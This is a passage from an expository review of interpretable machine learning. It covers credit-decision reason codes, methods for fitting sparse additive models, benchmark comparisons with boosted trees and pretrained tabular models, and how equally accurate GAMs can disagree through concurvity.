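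Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a decision against an applicant. The CFPB sets no fixed number, but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

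The four-reason guideline applies only to the letter, so a lender could use a model with 50 features and report four of them. The guideline therefore supports short explanations more than it supports sparse models.

The CFPB suggests two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with the average for all applicants, or compared with the average for those who only just passed. The first comparison is the one in the earlier loan example. For the second, suppose that applicants who just pass have on average 1 missed payment, an income of 60 thousand and a debt share of 0.4. The applicant's extra risk is then:

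| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.05 | +0.70 |
| Income | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| Debt share | +0.24 | +0.12 |

If the lender reports two reasons, the letter will list missed payments and debt under the first method, and missed payments and income under the second. The CFPB accepts either method, so the lender's choice of reference point can change which reasons the applicant is given.

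#### Reducing a credit model to ten features

Banks also use more complex models. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, cite a November 2024 European Banking Authority report that 54% of European banks were using AI to score credit or assess creditworthiness. They also write that logistic regression and related models still dominate default prediction, mainly because people can interpret them. Both can be true because the 54% is a share of banks, not of models or loans.

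Schwartz and colleagues propose using a complex model to find a simple one. They trained boosted trees on 87 features of loans from the American platform Lending Club, ranked the features by SHAP, and fitted EBMs to the top few. They trained on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested on later ones. Using more than ten features brought no substantial improvement. Some of the ten are separate columns for the same fact, such as whether the applicant rents and whether the applicant has a mortgage, so a person would count slightly fewer.

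This result is useful for a lender, but it is not a hard test of simplicity, because the more complex models did only slightly better than logistic regression even with all the features. The AUC was 0.665 for logistic regression, 0.669 for the boosted trees and 0.674 for the EBM. Schwartz and colleagues say that they did not tune these models extensively. A dataset on which the boosted trees were clearly better would show more about how much performance is lost by cutting features.

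They also advise leaving out pair terms where possible. Adding nine of them improved the results by at most 0.4%, and the one for income and loan amount seemed to raise the predicted risk of default for people with high incomes and small loans. This second objection may come from misreading the plot, which shows only the pair term's correction to the separate curves for income and loan amount. The total predicted risk for these applicants could still be low. If so, the example still supports leaving out pair terms, but because even specialists can misread them.

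### Rudin's argument and a reply from medicine

Rudin goes further than most practitioners. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, she proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. This is hard to prove, because failing to find such a model doesn't show that none exists. The review predicts that the rule would rarely, if ever, allow a black box for such decisions.

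The proposal depends on Rudin's claim that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, at least for tables of meaningful features. Rudin supports it with a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team to correct the data and discover false assumptions, and this improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm. It is an attractive argument, because a benchmark on a fixed dataset would miss the benefit entirely. But it comes from one of Rudin's own projects, and how often it holds elsewhere is an open question. (The next section covers benchmark accuracy.)

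Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. She reports that three simple rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, are equally accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, many of which people enter by hand. If each of 130 inputs had a 1% chance of a typing error, independently of the others, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and judges may not know this. With a readable formula, they could see that seriousness was missing and allow for it.

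Rudin thinks that adding explanations to a black box makes matters worse, because there are then two models to troubleshoot. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. In one of her image examples, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A saliency map shows which parts of an image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

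The strongest reply comes from medicine. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, but argues that they can be useful without solving the whole black-box problem. They can give doctors a working understanding of how a system behaves, help doctors and AI together make more accurate decisions, and help doctors justify those decisions. *Data over dialogue* (2025) grants that such explanations have some potential, but objects that they add further uncertainty, since a doctor may not know how the explanation method works or how faithful it is.

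The reply's objection to Rudin's 90% argument is reasonable. Doctors often rely on tests that are wrong more than a tenth of the time, and the important question is whether a test improves their decisions, which experiments can answer. But the objection doesn't justify using a black box when an interpretable model is equally accurate. It matters most when no such model exists. Rudin wrote that she had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but her examples came mostly from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the data often fit in a table. On photographs, such as those in Enouen and Liu's bird task, a GAM may be much less accurate than a neural network.

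## How few-feature additive models are fitted, and what they cost in accuracy

Rudin's rule against black boxes matters most where an interpretable model predicts about as well as a complex one. How often that happens depends partly on how people fit additive models, and the fitting methods have changed a lot since 1986.

### Backfitting

Linear regression can calculate all its coefficients in one step. A GAM has whole curves to estimate, and Hastie and Tibshirani's method, *backfitting*, estimates them one at a time:

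1. Set the constant to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Pick a feature. From each outcome, subtract the constant and the current contributions of all the other features.
3. Plot what is left against the chosen feature, draw a smooth curve through the points, and shift the curve so that it averages zero. This is the feature's new curve.
4. Move on to the next feature, and keep cycling until the curves stop changing.

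The cycling is necessary because features overlap. Suppose an outcome is exactly x1 + x2, where both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. For simplicity, suppose each curve is a straight line. On the first pass, x1 gets a slope of 1.5, because its slope also includes the effect of the part of x2 that moves with it, and x2 gets 0.75. On the second pass, the slopes are 1.125 and 0.94, and both soon settle at the correct value of 1.

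Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a loan defaults, need an extra step because their log-odds aren't observed. Hastie and Tibshirani replace each outcome with an approximate value on the log-odds scale and run backfitting on those values. They then recalculate the values from the new predictions and repeat until the predictions stop changing.

### Penalties that remove features

A curve that passes through every point fits the training data perfectly and predicts new cases badly. A model can also waste curves on features that hardly matter. One way to deal with both problems is to choose the constant and the curves that minimize a penalized total:

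(1/n) × (sum of L(yi, b + f1(xi1) + ... + fd(xid)) over all n cases) + α × (sum of ∫ fj″(t)² dt over all features) + λ × (sum of ‖fj‖ over all features)

The first part measures how badly the model fits. L is the loss for one case, such as half the squared difference between outcome and prediction, or the log-loss when the outcome is yes or no. The second part penalizes curvature. Since fj″ is zero for a straight line, a very large α turns the GAM into a linear regression. The third part penalizes using a feature at all, where ‖fj‖ is the typical size of the feature's contributions (their root mean square over the data). If every term is a straight line and every feature has a standard deviation of 1, ‖fj‖ is the absolute value of the coefficient, and the third part is the lasso penalty.

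Ravikumar, Lafferty and colleagues (2009), in *Sparse Additive Models*, extended the lasso to curves with a small change to backfitting. They leave the smoothing to step 3 and then shrink the curve P that it produces:

new curve = max(0, 1 - λ/‖P‖) × P

With λ = 0.3, a curve of typical size 1.2 keeps 75% of its height, while a curve of size 0.2 is set to zero, which removes its feature from the model. A penalty on the *squared* size would shrink weak curves without removing them. The unsquared penalty also shrinks the useful curves, so people often refit the remaining features without it.

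### Integer scores

A doctor who wants a score with at most five features can also impose that limit directly, but the calculation is much harder. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five features out of 50, and if each one gets a nonzero whole number of points between -5 and 5, there are about 200 billion possible scores.

RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin described in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2019), searches this space by minimizing

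average log-loss + C × (number of features with nonzero points)

A feature stays in only if it lowers the loss by more than C. The algorithm repeatedly approximates the loss from below with flat surfaces, which lets it discard large groups of scores without trying them. It can also calculate how far its current score could be from the best one. The search can take a long time.

Fitting an ordinary sparse model and then rounding its coefficients can distort the model. For example, coefficients of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2 become 0, 1 and 1, so one feature drops out and the other two become equal. Multiplying by 2.5 first gives 1, 1.75 and 3, which round to 1, 2 and 3 and keep the proportions much better. Dividing the total by 2.5 converts it back to log-odds. FasterRisk (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea. It finds a good sparse model with unrounded coefficients, swaps features in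 and out to collect others nearly as good, and then tries many multipliers for each, rounding the coefficients one by one to keep the loss low. It takes minutes and produces several scores for the user to choose from, but unlike RiskSLIM, it doesn't prove that the result is close to the best possible.

### How an EBM learns its curves

The EBM uses boosted trees instead of smooth curves. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes the procedure. The algorithm fits a shallow decision tree to the current errors, using only the first feature. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the model, recalculates the errors and moves on to the next feature. After the last feature it starts again, usually for many rounds. Because each tree uses a single feature, all of a feature's trees add up to one step-shaped curve, which the software can store as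 a lookup table.

The small steps matter when features are correlated. In the backfitting example, the first pass assigned most of the credit to x1, and some of it later had to be taken back. An EBM assigns each feature a little credit at a time, so the order of the features has much less influence. It also trains on several random subsamples and averages the resulting curves.

Pair terms are added afterwards. With 46 features there are 1,035 possible pairs, so the standard method, FAST, quickly estimates how much a crude joint term for each pair would reduce the remaining error, and keeps the best few. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, instead train a powerful black-box model, find the interactions it uses most often, and add those to an EBM. On small datasets, these EBMs ranked higher on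 average than those built with FAST. But their method may also select groups of three features, which a heat map can't display.

This procedure does not make an EBM sparse. Every feature gets a curve unless someone selects a smaller set first, as Schwartz and colleagues did with SHAP. Some newer methods do not train on the dataset at all. According to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), GAMformer, a model pretrained on other tables, estimates all the shape functions in a single pass over the data.

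### Accuracy on standard datasets

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested single-feature rules on 16 datasets and found that on most of them the rules were only a few percentage points less accurate than full decision trees. Hand (2006) argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that simple methods usually achieve most of the possible improvement over guessing, and that the small gains from complex methods may vanish in real use. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared modern GAMs with other models in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes their results as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

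The measured accuracy gap depends a lot on how the models are tuned. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce a benchmark from the EBM software's documentation, which gives AUCs on heart disease data of 0.898 for the EBM and 0.851 for XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. On UCI heart disease data, *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) reports 0.895 for an EBM and 0.908 for XGBoost. The EBM scores are nearly the same, but XGBoost scores much higher in the second benchmark. Zhao and Welsch tuned XGBoost's tree depth and learning rate, which may explain much of the difference, though the two benchmarks may also have prepared the data differently.

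Zhao and Welsch switched off the EBM's pair terms, so their comparison shows how much accuracy a strictly additive model loses. The average AUC over their six classification datasets was 0.855 for logistic regression, 0.877 for the EBM and 0.888 for XGBoost, so the EBM closed about two-thirds of the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost. On California house prices, one of their three regression datasets, linear regression explained 59% of the variance, the EBM 77% and XGBoost 84%.

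#### The largest comparison

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. They discarded the rest for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or the lack of a real prediction task. Researchers keep adding models to the benchmark's public leaderboard. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, include a version with 99 entries.

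Many of the newest entries are pretrained tabular models, which are neural networks trained on a huge number of other tables, often artificial ones. They take in the labelled rows of a new dataset and predict the unlabelled rows with no further training. The highest-ranked entry, Kumo-Tabular, is one of these models. LightGBM is the best of the established boosted-tree programs.

| | Elo, 51 datasets | Possible error reduction, 38 classification datasets | Possible error reduction, 13 regression datasets |
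|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 988 | 32% | 39% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 22% | 16% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 19% | 11% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 6% | 1% |

Elo, a rating borrowed from chess, measures how often one model beats another. A gap of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. LightGBM's 157-point lead over the EBM corresponds to winning on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular's lead over the EBM corresponds to winning on 98%.

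A model can win on nearly every dataset by a tiny margin, so the other columns are more informative. They show how much lower the best entry's error is on each dataset, on average. For classification with two outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.900, these averages would imply an AUC of about 0.903 for LightGBM and 0.922 for the best entry. For regression, if the best entry's typical error were 100, LightGBM's would be about 112, the EBM's 120 and a linear model's 163.

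The old claim still holds fairly well against boosted trees, at least for classification, but the gap to pretrained models is larger. A lender who chose an EBM over LightGBM in 2024 gave up very little accuracy on a typical classification task. Choosing an EBM now means giving up more, because the best alternative has improved. EBMs may contain pair terms, so a strictly additive model would probably do somewhat worse than the table suggests. The results in the first three rows also come from averaging several fitted models, which can break exact additivity, but the gap between the EBM and LightGBM is about the same without averaging.

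Small datasets are kinder to additive models. Jia and colleagues ranked six models on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than 10 features:

| | Average rank by absolute error |
|---|---|
| TabPFN (pretrained) | 1.63 |
| EBM with four interaction terms | 2.26 |
| XGBoost | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 |
| Smooth-curve GAM with the same four interaction terms | 4.65 |
| Decision tree | 4.78 |

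The EBM beat boosted trees here but not the pretrained model. The smooth-curve GAM ranked below plain linear regression even though it had the same interaction terms as the EBM, so the fitting method can matter as much as the form of the model.

#### Regression, classification and the number of features

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and included no black boxes. EBMs ranked first on the 137 regression datasets. They had a slight lead on the 79 classification datasets, where most of the other methods overlapped too much to be ranked reliably. On the leaderboard, linear models are also far behind in regression but much closer in classification. A classifier often only has to put cases on the correct side of a boundary, which a rough curve can do as well as an exact one.

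In the same benchmark, the lasso kept considerably fewer coefficients than ordinary linear regression, and the difference in their accuracy was not statistically significant across the regression datasets. Schwartz and colleagues also found that ten of 87 features were enough for their loan data. Together, these results suggest that leaving out features often reduces accuracy less than leaving out curves or interactions does. Neither study shows how few features a model can generally use before accuracy falls, and a limit of four or five could reduce it much more.

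#### When conditions change

TabArena splits its data at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. When a hospital buys a model from another hospital, its patients may differ from those the model was trained on. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, work out when a simpler model predicts better in a new setting like this.

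Suppose both hospitals share a linear pattern, and the first also has a nonlinear pattern whose mean squared size is V. In the second hospital, the nonlinear pattern has the same shape but only a fraction a of the strength. A linear model that ignores it has an added error of a²V there, while a flexible model that learned it at full strength has an added error of (1 - a)²V. The linear model is therefore better whenever a is below one half, even with unlimited training data. The proof doesn't depend on the simpler model being linear, so the same reasoning should apply to a GAM that leaves out interactions.

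Lin and colleagues point out that simplicity is no protection if the simple part of the model changes. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data is an example because it fits into a single additive term.

The available tests give this argument only limited support. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* withheld a quarter of the range of outcomes at a time and tested on that quarter. Regularized linear models such as the lasso held up relatively well, but EBMs remained among the best. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes tests on later periods and on new groups. LightGBM leads linear models by 242 Elo points there, compared with 423 on TabArena. We would expect a smaller lead if some complex patterns fail to carry over, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and the BeyondArena results don't include EBMs.

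### Why an accurate simple model may exist

*Interpretable Machine Learning* calls it "absolutely magical" that simple and accurate models exist for so many real datasets. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) offers an explanation based on the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models in a given class that predict almost as well as the best one.

Take a large class of complicated models, and suppose a share r of them belongs to the Rashomon set. Now take a smaller class of n simple models contained in the large one. If the simple models were a random sample of the large class, the chance that none of them was in the Rashomon set would be at most

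(1 - r)^n

With r = 1% and n = 500, the chance that none of the simple models is accurate is about 0.7%, so an accurate one almost certainly exists. With r = one in a million, the chance that at least one of the 500 is accurate is only about 0.05%. A small class also makes a good result on the training data less likely to be luck, because there are fewer models to choose from.

One objection to the random-sampling argument is that simple models aren't a random sample. Additive models all lack interactions, so if the outcome depends mainly on an interaction, none of them will capture it. Semenova, Rudin and Parr also give a version that doesn't need random sampling. It requires every complicated model to have a simple model within some distance of it, and the Rashomon set to contain a ball with at least that radius. The simple model nearest the ball's centre must then be in the set. This argument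 is sounder, but its first requirement fails for additive models whenever the larger class includes models with strong interactions.

Measuring r is also hard for a realistic class of models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr found that where the Rashomon set was large, different learning algorithms tended to perform about equally well. They suggest running several algorithms and looking for a simple model if the results are similar. This check is easy and sensible, though similar results don't prove that the set is large. Semenova and colleagues argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that noisy outcomes tend to enlarge the set. That would fit Schwartz and colleagues' loan data, where logistic regression did almost as well as boosted trees.

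Finding an accurate simple model can take a long time, even when one exists. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse decision tree took about a hundred times as long as the usual tree-growing method. A large Rashomon set also means there are many good models to choose from, and *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) shows that different GAM algorithms can lead to different conclusions about the same data.

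### Where additivity fails

According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), GAMs stay competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but lose accuracy when interactions among many features dominate. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tests several models on artificial datasets with three features. In one dataset, the effect of x2 is multiplied by a quantity that is positive for half the values of x3 and negative for the other half. The average effect of x2 is then close to zero, so the GAM's curve for x2 is almost flat. The GAM explained 53% of the variance in this dataset, and a GAM with pair terms explained 97%.

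Pair terms don't always solve the problem. In another dataset, the curve for x3 depends on the signs of both x1 and x2. The GAM explained 48% there, and the GAM with pair terms explained 71%.

This kind of dependence is nearly everywhere in text and images. A model that adds up one contribution per word must give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. It also has to give "not" a fixed value, even though the word reverses both praise and criticism. In a photograph, a dark pixel may belong to a bird's eye or to a shadow, and you can tell which only from the surrounding pixels. This is why Enouen and Liu's GAM did so badly on bird photographs.

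Rudin argues that some forms of interpretability are possible in computer vision without a loss of accuracy. That may well be true, but the claim is about other kinds of interpretable model and doesn't show that a sum of separate pixel effects can be accurate.

### Locally additive models

*Interpretability-by-Design* proposes a compromise called Conditionally Additive Local Models (CALM). CALM gives a feature several curves and a simple rule for choosing between them, instead of adding a heat map for every important pair of features. Every prediction is still a sum with one contribution per feature. In a CALM model of bike rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

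The training has three steps:

1. Train a black box, by default XGBoost, to learn the interactions.
2. For each feature that interacts strongly with others, grow a small decision tree that divides the data into regions where the feature's effect is nearly the same for everyone. Keep only the trees that help to reproduce the black box's predictions.
3. Fit one curve per region to the original data, using boosted trees as in an EBM.

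By default, the trees are at most two levels deep, which allows up to four curves per feature. Because two conditions can apply at once, CALM can represent some three-way interactions. It explained 99% of the variance in the artificial dataset where pair terms explained 71%.

The results on 24 real datasets are more modest. They count one model as better only if the difference exceeds the variation between repeated tests:

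| CALM compared with | Better | About equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM without pair terms | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| EBM with pair terms | 1 | 12 | 11 |

Where XGBoost beat the plain GAM, CALM typically closed about a third of the gap. Deeper trees closed more of it in regression, with a median of 17% at depth one, 37% at depth two and 49% at depth three, but the number of interactions a reader has to follow roughly doubled at each step. On average, CALM added eight curves to the GAM, compared with about 15 heat maps for the EBM with pair terms. In a small user study, participants answered more questions correctly from CALM's curves than from heat maps.

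CALM keeps one contribution per feature, but changing a feature can now also alter the score by switching the curves used for other features. In the bike model, temperature has one curve for hours up to 6 am and others for later hours. Moving the hour from 6 to 7 therefore also switches the temperature curve, and together such switches add between 36 and 334 rentals, depending on the other features. CALM's plots mark these points with dotted lines and show the direction of the jump with an arrow. A reader can work out the exact change between two hours on the same side of a line, but only a range for hours on opposite sides.

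### Rule-based terms

FlagGAM makes the terms simpler instead of more flexible. For classification, it replaces each numerical feature's curve with at most two rules, one for unusually low values and one for unusually high values. It chooses each cutoff by testing whether the outcome is more or less common beyond it than in a baseline group. In data on liver disease, for example, it found the rule "bilirubin of at least 5.94". Of the patients who met this rule, 58% had the most advanced stage, compared with 35% of all patients. The model then gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of the rules that apply.

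In this default form the model is still fully additive, and stricter than an EBM. Its average AUC on Zhao and Welsch's six classification datasets is 0.867, about halfway between logistic regression and the EBM. Zhao and Welsch also fed the rules into a random forest, which raised the average to 0.884 and nearly matched XGBoost. But the forest can combine rules in arbitrary ways, so the result is no longer a sum that a person can read, even though each input is a plain statement about a patient.

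Zhao and Welsch consider stability on poor data FlagGAM's clearest advantage. A missing value triggers no rule, so the model needs no estimate of it. When they deleted half of the values in the test data, FlagGAM's AUC fell by an average of 0.039 across three datasets, compared with 0.052 for the EBM and 0.056 for XGBoost. But FlagGAM started from a lower AUC, and after the deletions it was almost level with the EBM, at about 0.825 for FlagGAM and 0.822 for the EBM. When they added random noise to half of the numerical values, the EBM was still slightly more accurate. A bank with incomplete records might reasonably choose FlagGAM for its short rules, but these figures don't suggest that its predictions would be much better.

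## When equally accurate additive models disagree

A GAM's curves show exactly how it scores an applicant. People also read them as facts about the data, for example that risk falls with age or that race makes no difference. This is riskier, because two GAMs can predict equally well from the same data and still have very different curves.

### Nine algorithms on ten datasets

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues trained nine kinds of GAM on ten classification datasets from healthcare, finance, retail and criminal justice. Six of the nine were:

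| | How it builds its curves | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | Boosted trees, taking the features in turn | 0.866 |
| XGBoost with one feature per tree | Boosted trees, best feature first | 0.866 |
| Spline | Smooth curves | 0.865 |
| FLAM | Steps, with a penalty on jumps | 0.864 |
| EBM-BF | Like the EBM, but best feature first | 0.862 |
| Logistic regression | Straight lines | 0.853 |

XGBoost with deeper trees, which can use interactions, also averaged 0.866. Accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to choose between the first four.

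One of the datasets contains the records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS. The spline, FLAM and EBM-BF models all had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745 on this dataset. The spline model showed a strong effect of race on the risk of reoffending, while EBM-BF showed almost none. The spline curve for length of stay in jail rose steeply, while the FLAM curve was flat. An auditor who saw only one of these models could read it correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the data.

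Some algorithms cannot fit certain patterns. In data on intensive-care patients, someone had filled in the missing values of a lung measurement with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, so the EBM and FLAM curves for the risk of death drop sharply at 332. The spline cannot bend that quickly, so its curve is distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimates the risk for patients in that range.

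Other algorithms produce patterns that may not exist. The EBM's curve for blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. They also tested the algorithms on artificial outcomes generated from a known GAM, so that they could compare each fitted curve with the true one. When the true blood pressure curve was smooth, the tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. The treatment explanation may be right, but this result makes the EBM's dips weaker evidence for it.

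In the same test, each algorithm tended to do best on data generated by a model of its own kind. Nobody knows what kind of curve generated a real dataset, so Chang and colleagues scored each algorithm by its worst result, on a scale from 0 to 100. FLAM averaged 54, XGBoost 52, the EBM 38, the spline 35 and EBM-BF 23.

The study recommends tree-based GAMs and ranks the EBM narrowly ahead of XGBoost on six combined criteria. Without the criterion that rewards a model for using many features, XGBoost would be clearly ahead. Caruana, one of the study's authors, also helped to develop the EBM.

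### Sparse models and small groups

Because EBM-BF always picks the feature that reduces the error most, it may give weak features little or no weight. Chang and colleagues compared it with the ordinary EBM on the Florida data and on the Adult dataset of incomes from the 1994 US census. The table shows how much higher EBM-BF's log-loss was, with the sizes of the smaller groups in brackets. The two datasets label some groups slightly differently.

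| | Florida defendants | Adult incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.49% | +5.27% |
| White | -0.02% | +5.17% |
| Black | +0.72% | +5.37% |
| Asian | +6.48% (31) | +5.61% (1,039) |
| Native American | -2.26% (11) | +7.13% (311) |
| Other | +1.45% (343) | +19.05% (271) |

Such gaps arise partly because a feature that matters only to a small group hardly affects the average loss. The loss for the 31 Asian defendants rose from 0.470 to 0.500, but this adds only about 0.00015 to the average over all 6,172 people. RiskSLIM penalizes each feature by a fixed amount, so it would probably drop a feature that helped only them.

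When a model leaves out a feature, correlated features can also capture its effect. If race correlates with postcode, a sparse model can give race no weight while its curve for postcode reproduces the racial pattern. The model then looks unbiased to anyone who checks only the race term. It also treats everyone in a postcode alike, so it fits badly for people who differ from most of their neighbours.

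To test this explanation, Chang and colleagues removed race from the ordinary EBM. On the Florida data, the loss for Asian defendants rose by 6.08%, nearly the whole gap between the EBM and EBM-BF. On the Adult data, removing race raised the loss for "Other" by only 1.04%, and removing sex raised it by 0.47%. Most of the 19% must therefore come from something else about EBM-BF.

The small groups seriously weaken this evidence. If the losses come from test data, as the AUCs do, each test set contained only about five Asian defendants and one or two Native Americans. There are no margins of error for the groups, and the sparse model did better for Native American defendants. The percentages also make some differences look larger than they are. For "Other" in the Adult data, the loss rose from 0.137 to 0.164, so the typical probability given to the correct answer fell from about 87% to 85%.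 That is still a better fit than either model achieved for white people.

The study shows that a negligible change in overall loss can hide a larger change for a small group. It doesn't establish how often this happens, or how much worse it gets with a strict limit on features. EBM-BF has no such limit and is only moderately sparser than the EBM.

### Concurvity

Correlated features also explain much of the disagreement between equally accurate GAMs. Suppose every applicant in a bank's data opened their first credit account at age 20, so the length of their credit history is always their age minus 20. The table shows three models of the log-odds of default, and the feature contributions for an applicant aged 50 relative to an average applicant aged 40.

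| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for age | -0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Coefficient for years of history | 0 | -0.05 | -0.10 |
| Contribution of age | -0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contribution of history | 0 | -0.5 | -1.0 |
| Total | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 |

Each applicant in the data gets the same score from all three models, so testing their accuracy on similar applicants can't distinguish the models. Yet being 50 helps this applicant in model A, makes no difference in model B and hurts them in model C.

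The models differ for people who break the pattern. A 50-year-old who recently moved to the country might have only 2 years of credit history. Compared with the average applicant, their log-odds of default are 0.5 lower in model A, 0.9 higher in model B and 2.3 higher in model C. Their odds of default are therefore about 0.6 times the average applicant's in model A and about 10 times in model C.

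All three models are stable under small changes to the input. If two applicants differ by a year, no contribution differs by more than 0.1. The instability appears only when the bank changes the model, by switching algorithms or retraining on other loans. Either can change the explanation for an applicant whose details are the same. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) traces changes in feature rankings between retrained boosted models to a bias towards whichever feature the algorithm uses first. Jumps in a shape function cause the opposite problem, in which the model stays the same and a small change in the applicant alters the explanation.

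*Concurvity* is the version of this problem that involves curves. It occurs when a curve of one feature can be nearly reproduced by adding up curves of others. With two features, suppose that h1(x1) = h2(x2) for every case in the data. Then for any number c, the model can replace its curves f1 and f2 with

f1(x1) + c × h1(x1) and f2(x2) - c × h2(x2)

without changing a single prediction. Requiring each curve to average zero fixes the constants but not c.

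Checking for correlated features doesn't always reveal the problem. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x1 is normally distributed around zero and x2 is its absolute value. Their correlation is zero, but a GAM can learn a V-shaped function of x1 that reproduces x2 exactly.

More data sometimes helps. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes concurvity in the whole population, which more data cannot resolve, from concurvity that exists only in the sample. If the bank's applicants all started at 20 by coincidence, data from new applicants will eventually show which feature matters. The more closely the features are related, the harder it is to separate their effects.

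Equally accurate GAMs sometimes agree. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) fitted additive models to California house prices in four very different ways, including backfitting, boosted trees and neural networks. The curves agreed closely where data were plentiful and differed mainly at extreme values. But the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, and Di Cecco warns that agreement on such features may partly reflect the methods' shared bias toward smooth curves. Agreement between algorithms is therefore much less reassuring when features are correlated than when they are nearly independent.

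### Air pollution and deaths

Concurvity became a policy problem in 2002. Researchers had been using GAMs to estimate how many more people die on days with more particles in the air. Pollution varies with the season and the weather, which also affect deaths, so the models included curves for both. These curves could reproduce much of the variation in pollution.

Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002), in *New Problems for an Old Design*, describe what happened to their own estimate for the 90 largest American cities:

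| | Increase in deaths per 10 µg/m³ of particles |
|---|---|
| GAM with the software's default settings | 0.41% |
| GAM with stricter settings | 0.27% |
| Similar model with a different kind of spline | 0.21% |

The default settings had stopped the fitting before the estimates settled, a computing error that stricter settings fixed. The remaining difference between 0.27% and 0.21% comes from the choice of model, and Samet and colleagues warn against calling any one model "correct". They still found strong evidence that pollution increases deaths, but the last estimate is about half the first.

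The software also understated the uncertainty because it treated the curves as straight lines when it calculated standard errors. In simulations in *A New Variance Estimator for Parameters of Semiparametric Generalized Additive Models* (Flanders, Klein and Tolbert, 2005), variance estimates from commercial software were as much as 50% too small. According to *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality* (Dominici, McDermott and Hastie, 2004), the discovery delayed a federal review of air-quality standards, and officials asked for new analyses of the data behind nearly 40 published articles.

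### Penalizing correlated contributions

Siems and colleagues try to prevent the problem during training. They work with neural additive models, which are GAMs whose shape functions are small neural networks, and add a penalty to the loss:

λ × (average of |correlation between fi(xi) and fj(xj)| over all pairs of features)

In the loan example, this penalty would rule out model C, whose two contributions move in exactly opposite directions. It wouldn't favor model A or model B over the other, since each uses only one feature. Siems and colleagues likewise found that, when two features were identical, penalized models relied on one or the other, but neither consistently. When the correlation was 0.9 instead of 1, the models more often relied on the feature that determined the outcome.

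Siems and colleagues trained models of California house prices with and without the penalty, using 60 random starting points for each. Without the penalty, the contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled out. With the penalty, both contributions were small, and the importance of each feature generally varied less between starting points. The typical prediction error rose by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. For strongly correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude, the importance scores formed two clusters, because the penalty encourages the model to rely on one feature of the pair. The penalty therefore makes the explanation cleaner, but retraining may still change it.

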